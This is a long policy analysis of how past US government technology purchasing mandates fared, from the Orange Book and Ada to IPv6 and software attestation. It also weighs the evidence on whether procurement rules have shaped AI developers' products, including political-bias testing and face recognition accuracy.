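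The centre expected companies to start at C2 and work their way up as demand grew, but the demand never came. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had reached B2 or higher. IBM built a B2 version of the Xenix operating system and then gave it to a consulting firm, and Digital Equipment cancelled a high-security product because too few customers wanted it.

The government had by then lowered its aim. A 1987 policy required agencies that processed national security information to use C2 systems, and the slogan was "C2 by '92". Lipner's table of completed evaluations from 1984 to 1998 adds up as follows:

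| Rating | Evaluations completed |
|---|---|
| C1 | 1 |
| C2 | 32 |
| B1 | 28 |
| B2 | 6 |
| B3 | 5 |
| A1 | 4 |

Some products appear more than once because companies had new versions evaluated. The timing also fits the slogan poorly, since companies completed only 30 of the 76 evaluations by the end of 1992 and another 28 across 1994 and 1995.

The policy still led agencies to buy systems with a C2 rating, almost by default. Most large companies had their standard operating system evaluated, so an agency would have struggled to buy one without the rating. Individual logins, file permissions and security logs are now common, but Lipner leaves open whether companies would have added them without the policy.

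Customers had much less use for the other required features. By 1990 it was clear that businesses would not use the labels B1 required. In a Navy experiment, a labelled message system proved almost unusable, although labels did help in some specialised military settings. Lipner also says that customers never used some C2-type file controls that evaluators had insisted on.

A rating also covered only the configuration that the evaluators had examined. Schaefer acknowledges in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the criteria addressed standalone computers. Microsoft's Windows NT 3.5 earned its C2 rating in 1995 without a network connection. Most offices connected it to a network, so they were using a configuration that the evaluators had not rated.

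In the late 1990s, outside researchers began publishing flaws in commercial software, and the evaluated products held up no better than others. The Common Criteria, an international scheme, replaced the Orange Book in 1999. In 2014 the American office running that scheme concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost. Lipner thinks the Orange Book did more harm than good, mainly because the government was too small a customer to change how companies built their products.

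### GOSIP and the internet protocols

In the 1980s, computers from different manufacturers often could not exchange data. International standards bodies were designing a family of protocols called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) to solve this. A rival family, TCP/IP, had come out of Defense Department research and already worked. The internet uses TCP/IP today.

The US government chose OSI. In September 1986 the National Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST, brought together 19 government organisations to write a common purchasing specification called the Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile, or GOSIP (*History of Computer Communications*). NIST adopted it as a federal standard on 15 February 1989. It became compulsory for new network purchases and major upgrades on 15 August 1990 (*GOSIP Overview*).

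GOSIP named particular protocols, and accredited laboratories could test whether a product followed them, so buyers had a fairly precise requirement and an independent check. But the requirement applied only to purchases. An agency that needed the functions GOSIP covered had to buy OSI capability, yet it could also buy TCP/IP, run that instead, and still comply fully.

Agencies had good reasons to stay on TCP/IP. By 1990, many of the universities, laboratories and contractors they dealt with used it, and an office that switched its email to OSI would have needed a gateway to write to most of them. Suppliers faced a related problem, since few customers wanted OSI for its own sake.

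The products were also late. In June 1992, almost two years after GOSIP became compulsory, NIST told agencies in *TCP/IP or OSI?* (1992) that complete open solutions were not yet available and that they would have to choose a strategy in the meantime. NIST later acknowledged that OSI had fewer commercial products than the internet protocols.

OMB then asked for a review, and NIST set up the Federal Internetworking Requirements Panel to carry it out. In its final report in May 1994, the panel concluded that no single family of protocols met all of the government's needs, and advised agencies to choose protocols on technical and market grounds. That August NIST (1994) proposed changing the standard accordingly, and in 1995 it removed the requirement to buy OSI.

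No reliable figures seem to exist for how many agencies ran OSI networks or how much they spent on unused software. But TCP/IP clearly prevailed over OSI in government, as it did everywhere else, and the mandate did not noticeably delay this.

### The Ada mandate

The Defense Department used roughly 450 programming languages in the 1970s, which made its software expensive to maintain. It commissioned a new language, Ada, to replace most of them, and from 1987 it required Ada for new software. Congress added a similar requirement in 1990, limited to cases where Ada was cost-effective.

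The department strictly tested Ada compilers, the programs that translate a programmer's code into instructions a machine can run. Each compiler had to pass an official suite of tests before a project could use it. Getting projects to use Ada at all was much harder. Managers who preferred another language were supposed to apply for a waiver, but many ignored the process, according to *Ada and Beyond* (1997). The National Research Council, which advises the government on science and technology, produced the report after the department asked it to review the policy.

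The department had more than 50 million lines of Ada running in its weapon systems and was writing many more. The Council concluded that Ada produced better software at a lower lifetime cost for weapon control, electronic warfare and similar tasks. It admitted that the data were too patchy to prove this by themselves, so it also relied on anecdotes and expert judgement.

The mandate caused trouble because it covered all the software that the department maintained, including finance, logistics and medical systems. Businesses needed the same kinds of software, and companies had written good products for them in other languages. A logistics office could buy a commercial database and adapt it in months, or follow the policy and have programmers write much of the system in Ada. Programmers could connect Ada programs to commercial products, but those products changed so quickly that it was hard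 to keep the Ada code compatible.

The mandate did not make Ada popular either. Keller quotes a Rational Software executive who thought relaxing the policy might even help the language, because many engineers resented it for being compulsory.

The Council recommended keeping the Ada requirement for weapons software, dropping it for everything else, and spending about $15 million a year on Ada tools and support. It advised the department to drop the requirement entirely if that money was not provided. The department was already planning to end its investment in Ada that year.

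In the memo *Use of the Ada Programming Language* (29 April 1997), the Department of Defense official in charge of software policy ordered staff to revise the rules. He went further than the Council had advised by ending the Ada mandate for weapons too, and left each project to choose a language on engineering grounds.

Engineers still use Ada where it suits the work, in aircraft, railway signalling and other systems whose failure could kill people, but it never spread far into ordinary commercial software. The department ended up with fewer older languages, although its use of newer commercial ones was growing. The Council could not say how much of the reduction was due to the mandate.

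### Section 508 and vendors' accessibility reports

Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which Congress strengthened in 1998, has required federal agencies since 2001 to buy and use technology that people with disabilities can use. The U.S. Access Board, a federal agency, writes the technical standards. Since 2018 those standards have incorporated the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, a private consortium's voluntary standard that accessiBe claimed its product could satisfy. Their incorporation made the guidelines binding on every federal agency.

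Companies that sell to the government usually fill in a template from an industry association. The template lists each criterion, for example whether a blind person can operate the product from a keyboard, and the company states whether the product supports it fully, partly or not at all. No government laboratory has to confirm the answers, and the report has no pass mark. If nothing on the market meets every criterion, an agency may buy the product that comes closest.

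People who can't use an agency's technology can complain about the agency or sue it, but Section 508 gives them no claim against the company that made the product.

Most large software companies now publish these reports, so the paperwork has spread widely. Accessibility itself has lagged behind. GSA, which has to assess the whole government every year, has published three assessments:

| Assessment | Finding on agencies' most-viewed or most-used technology |
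|---|---|
| First | Less than 30% of the online content conformed |
| 2024 | A third or less was fully conformant |
| Fiscal year 2025 | Fewer than half of the items were fully conformant |

The first figure comes from FedScoop's *Government not meeting minimum accessibility standards on federal websites, GSA report finds*, the second from MeriTalk's *GSA Federal Agencies Lag on Online Accessibility* and the third from GSA's *FY 2025 Governmentwide Section 508 Assessment*. GSA changed its criteria for 2025 and calls the result a new baseline, so the apparent progress across the three figures may not be real. In the 2025 assessment, agencies averaged 1.96 on a five-point scale for conformance, and about half reported that they did not routinely test their technology.

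Conformance varied widely by type of product. Using data on 60 agencies, MeriTalk reports that 83% of the hardware tested by agencies conformed, compared with 72% of public websites, 47% of software and 38% of electronic documents. These rates probably overstate overall conformance, since agencies that test their technology are likely to take more care over it.

One would expect a purchasing rule to produce this gap between hardware and documents. A few large manufacturers make most of the hardware, and each can fix a problem once for every customer. Thousands of federal employees write the documents, and they don't learn to describe an image for a blind reader from a clause in a software contract. Similarly, the U.S. Access Board's *General Services Administration Publishes Annual Governmentwide Section 508 Assessment* (2026), as reposted by the Southeast ADA Center, reports that agencies'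 purchasing practices have become stronger but that the government still falls short of its legal duty.

Section 508 has nevertheless outlasted most other computing mandates. It is a statute, so no budget director can withdraw it, and it has organised supporters who would object if Congress tried to repeal it. Other disability laws in the United States and Europe also give companies reasons to make accessible products.

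### Two decades of IPv6 deadlines

Every device on the internet needs an address. The older addressing system, IPv4, has about 4.3 billion, too few for the devices now in use. The newer system, IPv6, has vastly more. The two don't work together directly, so most organisations run both during the transition.

OMB has set deadlines for agencies three times:

| Memorandum | Deadline | What agencies had to do | Later evidence |
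|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | June 2008 | Make their main networks able to carry IPv6 | A demonstration was enough, and agencies did not have to keep using it |
| 2010 | End of fiscal years 2012 and 2014 | Run public services, then internal systems that reach the internet, on IPv6 | In early 2020, about 25% of web traffic, 45–50% of email services and 80–85% of the servers that look up web addresses |
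| 2020 (M-21-07) | End of fiscal year 2025 | Run at least 80% of networked devices and systems on IPv6 alone | No agency had announced success by October 2025 |

Nextgov's *OMB to Agencies* (2020) reported the 2020 estimates, which came from NIST. By those estimates, most web services still used the old system more than seven years after their deadline.

A purchasing rule supported the memoranda. Since 2009 the FAR has required agencies to specify IPv6 in the networked products they buy, unless their chief information officer waives the requirement. NIST wrote a technical profile of what a product should do and set up a test programme with accredited laboratories, in which suppliers declare the results. eWeek's *White House Sets IPv6 Adoption Timeline for Federal Agencies* describes how the 2010 memorandum relied on both.

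The federal IPv6 purchasing requirement is better than most because the protocol is precisely specified, outside laboratories test for it, and the rule has been in place for 17 years. Major manufacturers of network equipment have long supported IPv6. But agencies found that many other products supported it only in name, according to HSToday's *If Not Now, When?*, an opinion article by a former co-chair of the federal IPv6 task force. Some products could pass IPv6 traffic but lacked the management tools or logs they provided for IPv4, which the article describes as treating IPv6 as a "checkbox".

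Suppose a company sells $20 million of security equipment a year to agencies. It can add enough IPv6 support to pass the test for $1 million, but matching every IPv4 feature would cost another $5 million. As long as agencies run mostly on IPv4, few of them will notice the missing features, so the company spends only the $1 million. When an agency then tries to switch, its security staff can't monitor the IPv6 traffic properly, and it goes back to IPv4. The company can then correctly cite low IPv6 use as a reason not to add the missing features.

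The HSToday article also blames old systems, tight budgets, a shortage of trained staff and the lack of any real consequence for missing a deadline. Its author campaigned for the policy and inferred failure partly from the absence of any announced success. An agency that had reached 80% would have had every reason to announce it, though silence doesn't prove that none did.

IPv6 has done better outside government. About half of American internet use had moved to it by 2025, and in India the share was above 77%. Phone companies with hundreds of millions of new customers needed addresses, and IPv4 had run out. India reached that share without American purchasing rules, which is reason to doubt that those rules did much for the worldwide growth of IPv6. They may have helped get IPv6 support into network equipment a few years earlier.

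### Secure-software attestation

In 2020 hackers working for Russia hid malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, a company whose software many federal agencies used. President Biden responded in May 2021 with an executive order on cybersecurity. The order led NIST to publish the Secure Software Development Framework in February 2022. The framework is a voluntary list of good practices for companies, such as protecting the systems on which programmers build software and checking code for known flaws.

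In September 2022, OMB's memorandum M-22-18, *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain*, allowed agencies to use software only if the producer attested that it followed selected practices from NIST's Secure Software Development Framework. A second memorandum extended the deadlines. The government released the standard attestation form on 11 March 2024 and opened an online repository for completed forms a week later (CISA's *Repository for Software Attestation and Artifacts Now Live* (2024)). Agencies had to collect forms for critical software by 8 June and for other software by September.

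A producer's chief executive, or someone the chief executive chose, signed the form. The producer didn't have to attach evidence, although it could submit an outside assessor's report instead of vouching for itself. A producer that could not attest to every required practice had to list the missing ones, explain how it was reducing the risk, and give a plan for adopting them. If the agency found this unsatisfactory, it was supposed to stop using the software.

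The planned FAR rule was not ready in time, so the Department of Commerce's *Procurement Memorandum 2024-08* (2024) gave the department's purchasing staff an interim procedure, and other agencies had to devise their own.

The best record of what happened comes from the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC), a federal agency that insures private pensions. Its auditors published the PBGC Office of Inspector General's *PBGC's Software Self-Attestation Efforts Need Improvement* (2025) after examining the agency's critical software:

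- The agency had identified 75 critical products, and attestations for 22 were still outstanding.
- Of the 26 forms the auditors reviewed, 16 were incomplete and nine had arrived after the deadline.
- Two producers said they could not follow all the practices. Neither supplied everything that OMB required in that situation, and the agency kept using both products.

Officials told the auditors that a small agency had too little leverage to make software companies fill in the form properly. They planned to accept the risk of using products without the form.

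The largest federal buyer, the Defense Department, also did badly, so size was not the only problem. As of October 2024, it had no complete inventory of the software that needed attestations and no date for finishing the collection, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *The DoD's FY 2024 Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2025). The published version omits the number of forms the department had. Two agencies are too few to represent the whole government, and no governmentwide compliance rate appears to be public.

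The attestation requirement ended on 23 January 2026, when OMB's director rescinded both memoranda. The Trump administration had already dropped the plan to write attestation into the FAR (Crowell & Moring, *Software De-Simplified*, 2026). In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, Vought (2026) called the process unproven and burdensome, and wrote that it "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". He also argued that it kept agencies from setting requirements that suited their own needs and neglected insecure hardware. Agencies may still use the form.

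Lipner, by then executive director of SAFECode, an industry group for software security, disagreed about the burden. He argued in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that a company with a mature security programme would already meet the requirements and only had to say so. He thought the loss of consistency mattered more. One attestation had been valid for the entire government, but each agency might now ask for something different, and companies would spend time on paperwork that they could have spent on security.

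Both arguments leave open whether weaker companies improved their practices in order to sign the form, and nobody seems to have measured this. If good companies already followed the practices, the form's value depended on that improvement. The PBGC audit partly supports Vought's complaint about paperwork, since staff chased forms that did not affect which software the agency used. But suppliers might have responded differently to an agency that stopped using noncompliant products. The policy never had a long test, because less than 20 months passed between the first deadline and the rescission.

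### Why did some requirements take hold?

The table compares the conditions that might explain the results. It separates C2 from the higher Orange Book ratings because their outcomes were so different.

| Standard | Precise test? | Outside checker? | Demand apart from the rule | Ways around it | How long it lasted | What customers used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2 security | Partly, as evaluators kept reinterpreting it | Yes | Strong for the basic controls | Few needed, since most systems had a rating | 1987 to 1999 | Logins, permissions and logs |
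| B2 security and above | Partly | Yes | Very little | Most agencies had no duty to buy it | 1983 to 1999 | A few specialised systems |
| GOSIP | Yes | Yes | Weak | Buy it and run TCP/IP | 1990 to 1995 | TCP/IP |
| Ada | Yes, for compilers | Yes, for compilers | Mainly weapons and safety-critical systems | Waivers, which many projects didn't bother to seek | 1987 to 1997 | Ada in weapons, other languages elsewhere |
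| Section 508 | Partly, since some criteria need human judgement | Usually not | Some, helped by other disability laws | Exceptions in the rules | Since 2001 | Better hardware than software or documents |
| IPv6 | Yes, for products | Yes | Weak at first, strong once addresses ran out | Waivers and missed deadlines | Since 2005, with changing targets | Mostly both systems together |
| Software attestation | No | Optional | Unclear | Extensions, waivers and accepting the risk | 2022 to 2026 | Unknown |

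Demand comes closest to explaining which technologies customers used. Businesses wanted passwords and file permissions, so those parts of C2 spread. They didn't want security labels or OSI, and testing didn't change that. IPv6 stalled for years despite a clear specification, then grew quickly among phone companies that needed it.

Ada took hold in weapons software even though hardly any private customers wanted it there. The Defense Department was nearly the whole market for that software and paid for the extra work, so suppliers could not ignore its preference in favour of other customers. The same mandate failed in office software, where suppliers had plenty of other customers. The government's share of the market therefore seems to matter more than the amount it spends.

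A precise test with an independent checker makes a company build the product described, but it doesn't make anyone use it. The check is still useful, since Section 508 and software attestation mostly lacked one and left buyers dependent on what suppliers told them. GOSIP and IPv6 had the clearest tests of the six standards, and agencies bought plenty of equipment that passed, but buying it didn't ensure that they used the protocols. A test can even misdirect effort, as it did when companies wrote design documents for Orange Book evaluators. The Pentagon's security requirements for contractors, NIST SP 800-171, are different because they apply to how a company runs its own computers, so a company that really meets them has already put them into practice.

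Waiver processes weakened standards most when requesting a waiver was harder than ignoring the rule. Ada projects skipped the process without any obvious penalty, and the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC) kept using software without valid attestations. The C2 security standard needed few waivers because agencies could comply by buying the ordinary product. This suggests that the number of waivers depends partly on the required product, since officials try to avoid the requirement when that product is worse or more expensive than the one they would otherwise choose.

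The case for stable rules is more mixed. Companies had little reason to rebuild their development process for an attestation requirement that the government kept delaying and then dropped. But Section 508 has been in force for 25 years, and much of the government's technology still doesn't conform to it. A lasting rule gives suppliers time to respond, but someone also has to check the results and act on them.

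Six mandates are too few to separate the effects of five conditions, particularly since several of the conditions tend to occur together. These are also mandates that people wrote about, often because something went wrong. A requirement that suppliers met without trouble and customers took for granted would have left fewer audits and retrospectives.

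## Have these routes changed what AI developers do?

There is little good evidence so far that a government rule on buying AI has changed how a general-purpose model behaves. The best-documented case of official guidance shaping an AI product is still hiring software, which vendors tuned to pass the four-fifths rule in response to discrimination law rather than a contract.

Effects are hard to prove because developers change their models every few months anyway. A convincing study would have to show that developers changed something after a rule applied to them, and that similar developers outside the rule did not. If the aim is to influence AI generally, the change should also appear in products they sell to other customers.

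### Purchasing rules with measurable effects

Economists have measured effects like this for other purchasing rules. In the 2000s, some Californian cities required new municipal buildings to meet an environmental standard, usually LEED, a certification scheme run by a private non-profit. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) examines whether private developers in those cities also adopted LEED, although the rules didn't apply to them.

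The cities that adopted a rule were larger, richer and greener to begin with, so Simcoe and Toffel matched 26 adopting cities to 180 others with similar populations and a similar share of Toyota Priuses among registered cars, a rough measure of how much residents cared about the environment. Between 2001 and 2008, developers in the adopting cities registered about two more private LEED buildings for each year the rule had been in force, which Simcoe and Toffel put at a 30% increase.

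In cities that had no rule but bordered a city with one, the increase was about 12%. That makes it less likely that quicker permits for green buildings in the adopting cities alone explain the effect. Local architects and contractors probably account for part of the effect. More of them passed the LEED exam in and around cities with a rule, and private developers could then hire people who already knew the standard.

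The evidence for the 30% figure is weaker than it appears. When Simcoe and Toffel compared the same cities before and after adoption, the effect was positive but not statistically significant in the adopting cities, though it was significant in neighbouring ones. They also counted registrations, not energy savings. They warn against assuming the same effect in markets where government is a small customer. US federal, state and local governments account for about a quarter of the country's spending on maintenance and repair construction.

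Miller (2017), in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, studied Executive Order 11246, which President Johnson signed in 1965 and President Trump revoked in 2025. The order required larger federal contractors to make good-faith efforts to employ minorities in proportion to their share of the qualified local workforce. This duty applied at every site a firm owned, including those that did no government work.

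Miller used reports that firms filed from 1978 to 2004 to follow about 36,000 workplaces whose owners became federal contractors and later stopped. Before the first contract, the black share of employees at these workplaces followed the same trend as the share at firms that never had a contract. Five years after the first contract, the share was about 0.8 percentage points higher, or a little more than one additional black worker at a typical site of 170 people.

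The black share of the firms' employees rose another 0.8 percentage points in the five years after they stopped being contractors. Miller argues that some firms had invested in better ways of judging applicants, which remained useful without the contract, but the evidence for this is only suggestive. Miller also checked whether firms were raising the share to prepare for their next contract. Firms that later won one had not increased their black share any faster than those that didn't.

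Enforcement was light. The Labor Department reviewed about 1% of covered workplaces in 2004, and the government had debarred 43 companies by 2001. So even when reviews are rare, a contract term can change a company's behaviour, and the change can outlast the contract.

But the same rule seems to have stopped working. In *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?*, Amano-Patiño, Aramburu and Contractor (2022) found no increase in the black share of the workforce at firms that came under it between 2001 and 2014. They based their method on Miller's and had better data linking individual workers to their employers, according to the Census Bureau version of the paper. At government-audited workplaces, they found a gap between complying with the rule as written and making changes that affected the workforce. A firm could file the required plan every year and go on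 hiring as before, and an AI vendor could similarly submit a bias report without changing its product.

### What companies did when nobody could enforce a promise

The voluntary commitments that companies made at the White House in 2023 give a baseline for what developers do without enforcement. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that signed, using 30 yes-or-no questions based on the eight commitments. One question was whether a company had a programme for detecting insiders who might steal its model weights.

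Two researchers answered each question separately, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the commitments' vague wording. For example, it isn't obvious what a company has to do to "advance privacy".

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after most of the others, scored lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven scored zero. (The body of the paper gives an average of 22.9%, but with eleven zeros and a top score of 66.7%, the average can't be above 21%.) They averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let a federal institute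 test their models.

The highest average, 92%, was for the commitment to mark AI-generated audio and images. Half the companies made no models that generate audio or images, so most of those companies met the commitment without doing anything. The eight that did make such models still averaged 84%.

These scores measure disclosure and may understate what companies did, since a company has good reasons not to publish details such as how it protects its model weights. Wang and colleagues also didn't score the companies before they signed, or any companies that never signed, so a high score can't show that the pledge changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined that September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Every company had described what its models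 could do, which it would do anyway to sell them.

### Did the "woke AI" order lead to political-bias tests?

OpenAI and Anthropic both published detailed tests of political bias within four months of Executive Order 14319, which set the Unbiased AI Principles for federal purchases. Fortune (2025) linked Anthropic's publication to the administration's campaign against "woke AI", and the timing does look suspicious. A longer list of dates makes the order a less likely cause:

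| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Anthropic starts training Claude on traits such as discussing politics objectively |
| January 2025 | President Trump calls for AI free from "ideological bias" in an earlier order |
| February 2025 | Anthropic starts reporting a political-bias assessment for each new model |
| April 2025 | Meta announces that Llama 4 leans less strongly than its predecessor on contentious topics |
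| 15 July 2025 | OpenAI announces that it is developing new tests of political bias |
| 23 July 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14319 |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| 9 October 2025 | OpenAI publishes its test and results |
| 13 November 2025 | Anthropic publishes an automated version of its test |
| 11 December 2025 | OMB tells agencies to put the principles into contracts |
| 19 October 2026 | GSA's contract clause takes effect |

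OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, ranging from an angry liberal one to an angry conservative one. A version of GPT-5 then graded the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing to answer without good reason

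GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 real ChatGPT answers showed any sign of political bias. But OpenAI wrote the questions, set the standard and used its own model as the grader. GPT-5 also came out only 15 days after Trump signed the order, so OpenAI must have done most of the training before then.

Work on the test had also started before the order. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025), published eight days before it, announced that the company was building new bias tests based on how people really use ChatGPT. Political pressure may still have played a part, because Trump had complained about biased AI since January. Earlier in July, Missouri's attorney general had also demanded that OpenAI and three other companies explain why their chatbots ranked Trump poorly on antisemitism.

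Commercial motives are at least as plausible an explanation. In a Stanford study described by Harrison (2025), both Republicans and Democrats thought that popular models leaned left on contentious topics. More users trusted a model when the researchers prompted it to take a more neutral stance. A company that wants customers from both parties therefore has a reason to work on neutrality even if it sells nothing to the government. EU law and California's SB 53 are weaker explanations because neither requires a model to be politically neutral.

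### Have the models become more neutral?

Anthropic's test uses matched prompts, such as requests for one essay in favour of Democratic healthcare policy and one in favour of Republican policy. A grading model then checks whether both answers are equally thorough and well argued. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports the results for 1,350 such pairs:

| Model | Even-handedness |
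|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 94% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 66% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading, which raises the same worry as OpenAI's test. Anthropic addressed this better by repeating part of the grading with GPT-5, whose grades matched Claude's on 92% of the pairs. The comparison between companies is less exact, because Anthropic ran Claude with its usual standing instructions and GPT-5 and Gemini without any.

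Llama 4's result also depended heavily on who designed the test. Meta had reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of requests on debated political and social topics, but Anthropic found that it refused 9%, the highest rate of the six models tested.

Anthropic reported similar scores for its later models, 96% for Sonnet 4.6 and 95% for Opus 4.7. There was little room for improvement, so the flat scores are weak evidence against an effect. Anthropic tested Opus 4.7 even though the model came out after February 2026, when Trump told agencies to stop using the company's products. Federal sales were therefore probably not its only reason for testing, although it was fighting in court to undo the government's measures.

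Outside measurements don't show a clear improvement either. A year after the order, a Washington Post analysis found that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly all of about 29 sensitive topics, according to 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026). Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning views 43% of the time and both sides 47% of the time, but never only the right-leaning view. The Post and the Stanford researchers used different questions and methods, so their results can't show whether models' political leanings changed between 2025 and 2026.

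Claude's results in the two tests are compatible, because a model can help a Democrat and a Republican equally well with their essays and still lean left when answering open questions. A shift to the right after July 2025 would not prove that the order had worked. In a study published that February, Yifei Liu and colleagues had already found that newer versions of ChatGPT were moving right on a standard political questionnaire, though they remained left of centre.

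A much better study is possible, because Anthropic published its questions and grading instructions. Researchers could use them to test models released before and after the order, including some from developers that sell little or nothing to the US government, such as Mistral in France and DeepSeek in China. Mistral would be the better comparison, because Chinese developers face political pressure of their own. If scores rose only for the federal suppliers, that would be decent evidence that the order had an effect. The researchers would also need questions that today's models often fail, or every developer would score near 95%.

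### Documents supplied to federal agencies

OMB's M-26-04 is more likely to have changed developers' paperwork than their models, because large developers already published most of what agencies must request. Wang and colleagues scored the 16 signatories using documents from a year before the memorandum, and found that all of them reported their models' capabilities and all except Apple listed inappropriate uses.

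The extra disclosures an agency can ask for, such as bias-test results, could reveal more, but vendors send them to the agency and don't have to publish them. To tell whether the requests had changed a model, a researcher would need to see the documents and, ideally, an earlier version of them from the same developer.

Better public documentation would be hard to attribute to M-26-04 in any case. A developer that improves its model card in 2026 may be responding to the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, or a bank that asks the same questions before buying.

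The contract clauses should eventually provide better evidence, but they are new. GSA's took effect only in October 2026 (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). The Department of Energy issued its clause in May, but even a contractor that signed immediately would not have to repeat its yearly bias check until May 2027. Comparing the first two years' results might show whether vendors fix the problems they find.

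Enforcement has been slow as well. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government a model that isn't truth-seeking are "pretty harsh". According to a later Lawfare article, the administration had not applied any, even when it received evidence of inaccurate models. Meanwhile, the industry has pushed to soften GSA's clause. 商傳媒 reports that BSA, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, argued that language models produce probable answers and cannot be perfectly accurate.

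### Face recognition tests as a condition of sale

NIST has tested face recognition software for more than two decades, so its record is longer than the one for language models. It runs the algorithms on large collections of photographs that the developers haven't seen. NIST's 2019 report on demographic differences covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers. When comparing two photographs, many of these algorithms wrongly matched different people 10 to 100 times more often if they were black or Asian than if they were white.

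Participation in NIST's testing is, by itself, weak evidence of government buyers' influence. Many of the developers are foreign companies with little prospect of American government contracts, and a high ranking helps them sell to banks, airports and phone makers. Amazon, by contrast, had marketed its face recognition service to American police but did not take part in the 2019 study, saying that its cloud service didn't suit the format of NIST's test.

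Some buyers have since made the test compulsory. Since July 2022, Virginia has allowed police to use a face recognition algorithm only if it found at least 98% of true matches in a relevant NIST test and its performance varied little between demographic groups. Developers that want to sell to Virginia's police therefore have to submit their algorithms to NIST. This condition is strong because the government does the testing and the law sets a pass mark. But Clearview AI, which sells mainly to police, had already entered NIST's tests in 2021, after years of criticism that no independent body had checked its accuracy.

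The algorithms have also become far more accurate. NIST found that the share of searches that failed to find the right person fell from 4% in 2014 to 0.2% in 2018, and it credited a new technique, deep neural networks. That improvement came before Virginia's rule, and developers everywhere were adopting the technique. Public rankings may have sped it up by showing developers how far behind they were, but every developer could see them, so there is no comparison group.

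Virginia's 98% pass mark would be easier to study. A researcher could check whether algorithms that had just missed it improved faster after 2022 than those already above it, and whether the gaps between demographic groups narrowed more in algorithms from companies that sell to American police than in those from companies that don't.

### Local governments and California

A single city has little power over a large AI company, so San José and other local governments formed the GovAI Coalition in late 2023 to ask vendors the same questions. Hundreds of public agencies have joined. The coalition asks vendors to fill out a standard fact sheet covering a system's training data, how well it performs and how they checked it for bias. San José publishes a register of the AI systems it uses, where residents can look up some of this information.

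California's state government has its own form. Its 2024 purchasing guidelines require companies bidding for state contracts to disclose whether their product includes generative AI and describe it, and the department buying the product then assesses the risk. In both cases, the form clearly causes the disclosure, because the vendor fills it in for that buyer. But a completed form doesn't show whether the vendor also improved the product.

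The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) calls procurement the first line of defence for responsible AI in the public sector. How well this defence works depends largely on who reads the answers to procurement questions. For *AI Procurement Checklists* (2024), Zick, Kortz and colleagues interviewed officials who had worked with purchasing checklists in Canada, Brazil and Singapore. They also asked a Harvard machine-learning group to find ways to satisfy one checklist while defeating its purpose.

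The group found many vendor answers that could mislead a buyer. A vendor could claim that its model was too complex to explain, when a simple model would have been just as accurate. Or it could show that a tool for predicting reoffending was equally accurate for black and white people, even though its errors might mostly overestimate the risk for black people and underestimate it for white people. An expert would ask about the type of error, but an ordinary purchasing officer might accept the answer.

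Some products bypass the checklist. One city that Zick and colleagues spoke to used AI-equipped cameras for a parking study in a neighbourhood with a history of heavy policing, under a contract too small for the full purchasing process. Elsewhere, officials bought software for managing welfare cases without realising at first that it would use AI to prioritise them. Nari Johnson of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities and similarly found that the cities often acquired AI outside the normal bidding process.

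Self-reporting can fail on the government's side too. In 2025 the news site CalMatters reported that nearly 200 Californian state bodies had told the state's technology department they used no high-risk automated systems. Yet the state's prison system was scoring inmates on how likely they were to reoffend. A department that doesn't recognise its own system as risky is unlikely to press the vendor about it.

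### How much is federal business worth to a developer?

For the largest developers, federal sales are a small part of revenue. The Pentagon's 2025 contract with OpenAI was worth up to $200 million. Even if the Pentagon had paid all of it that year, it would have been about 1.5% of OpenAI's revenue of about $13 billion, and OpenAI has grown a great deal since. Civilian agencies paid almost nothing at first, because in 2025 GSA arranged for them to get ChatGPT and Claude for a year for $1.

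The government is a smaller AI customer than contract totals can suggest. The $4.6 billion often quoted for federal AI contracts in 2023 was their maximum potential value. Agencies had committed only about $675 million, according to Brookings, and much of that went to companies that build systems for the Pentagon rather than to developers of general-purpose models.

Government's share is much smaller here than in the construction market that Simcoe and Toffel discussed, where it was a quarter, so their 30% is probably too optimistic a guide. Palantir, by contrast, earned about 42% of its 2024 revenue from the US government, so it would find a federal requirement much harder to refuse. But it mostly builds on other companies' models and can't retrain them.

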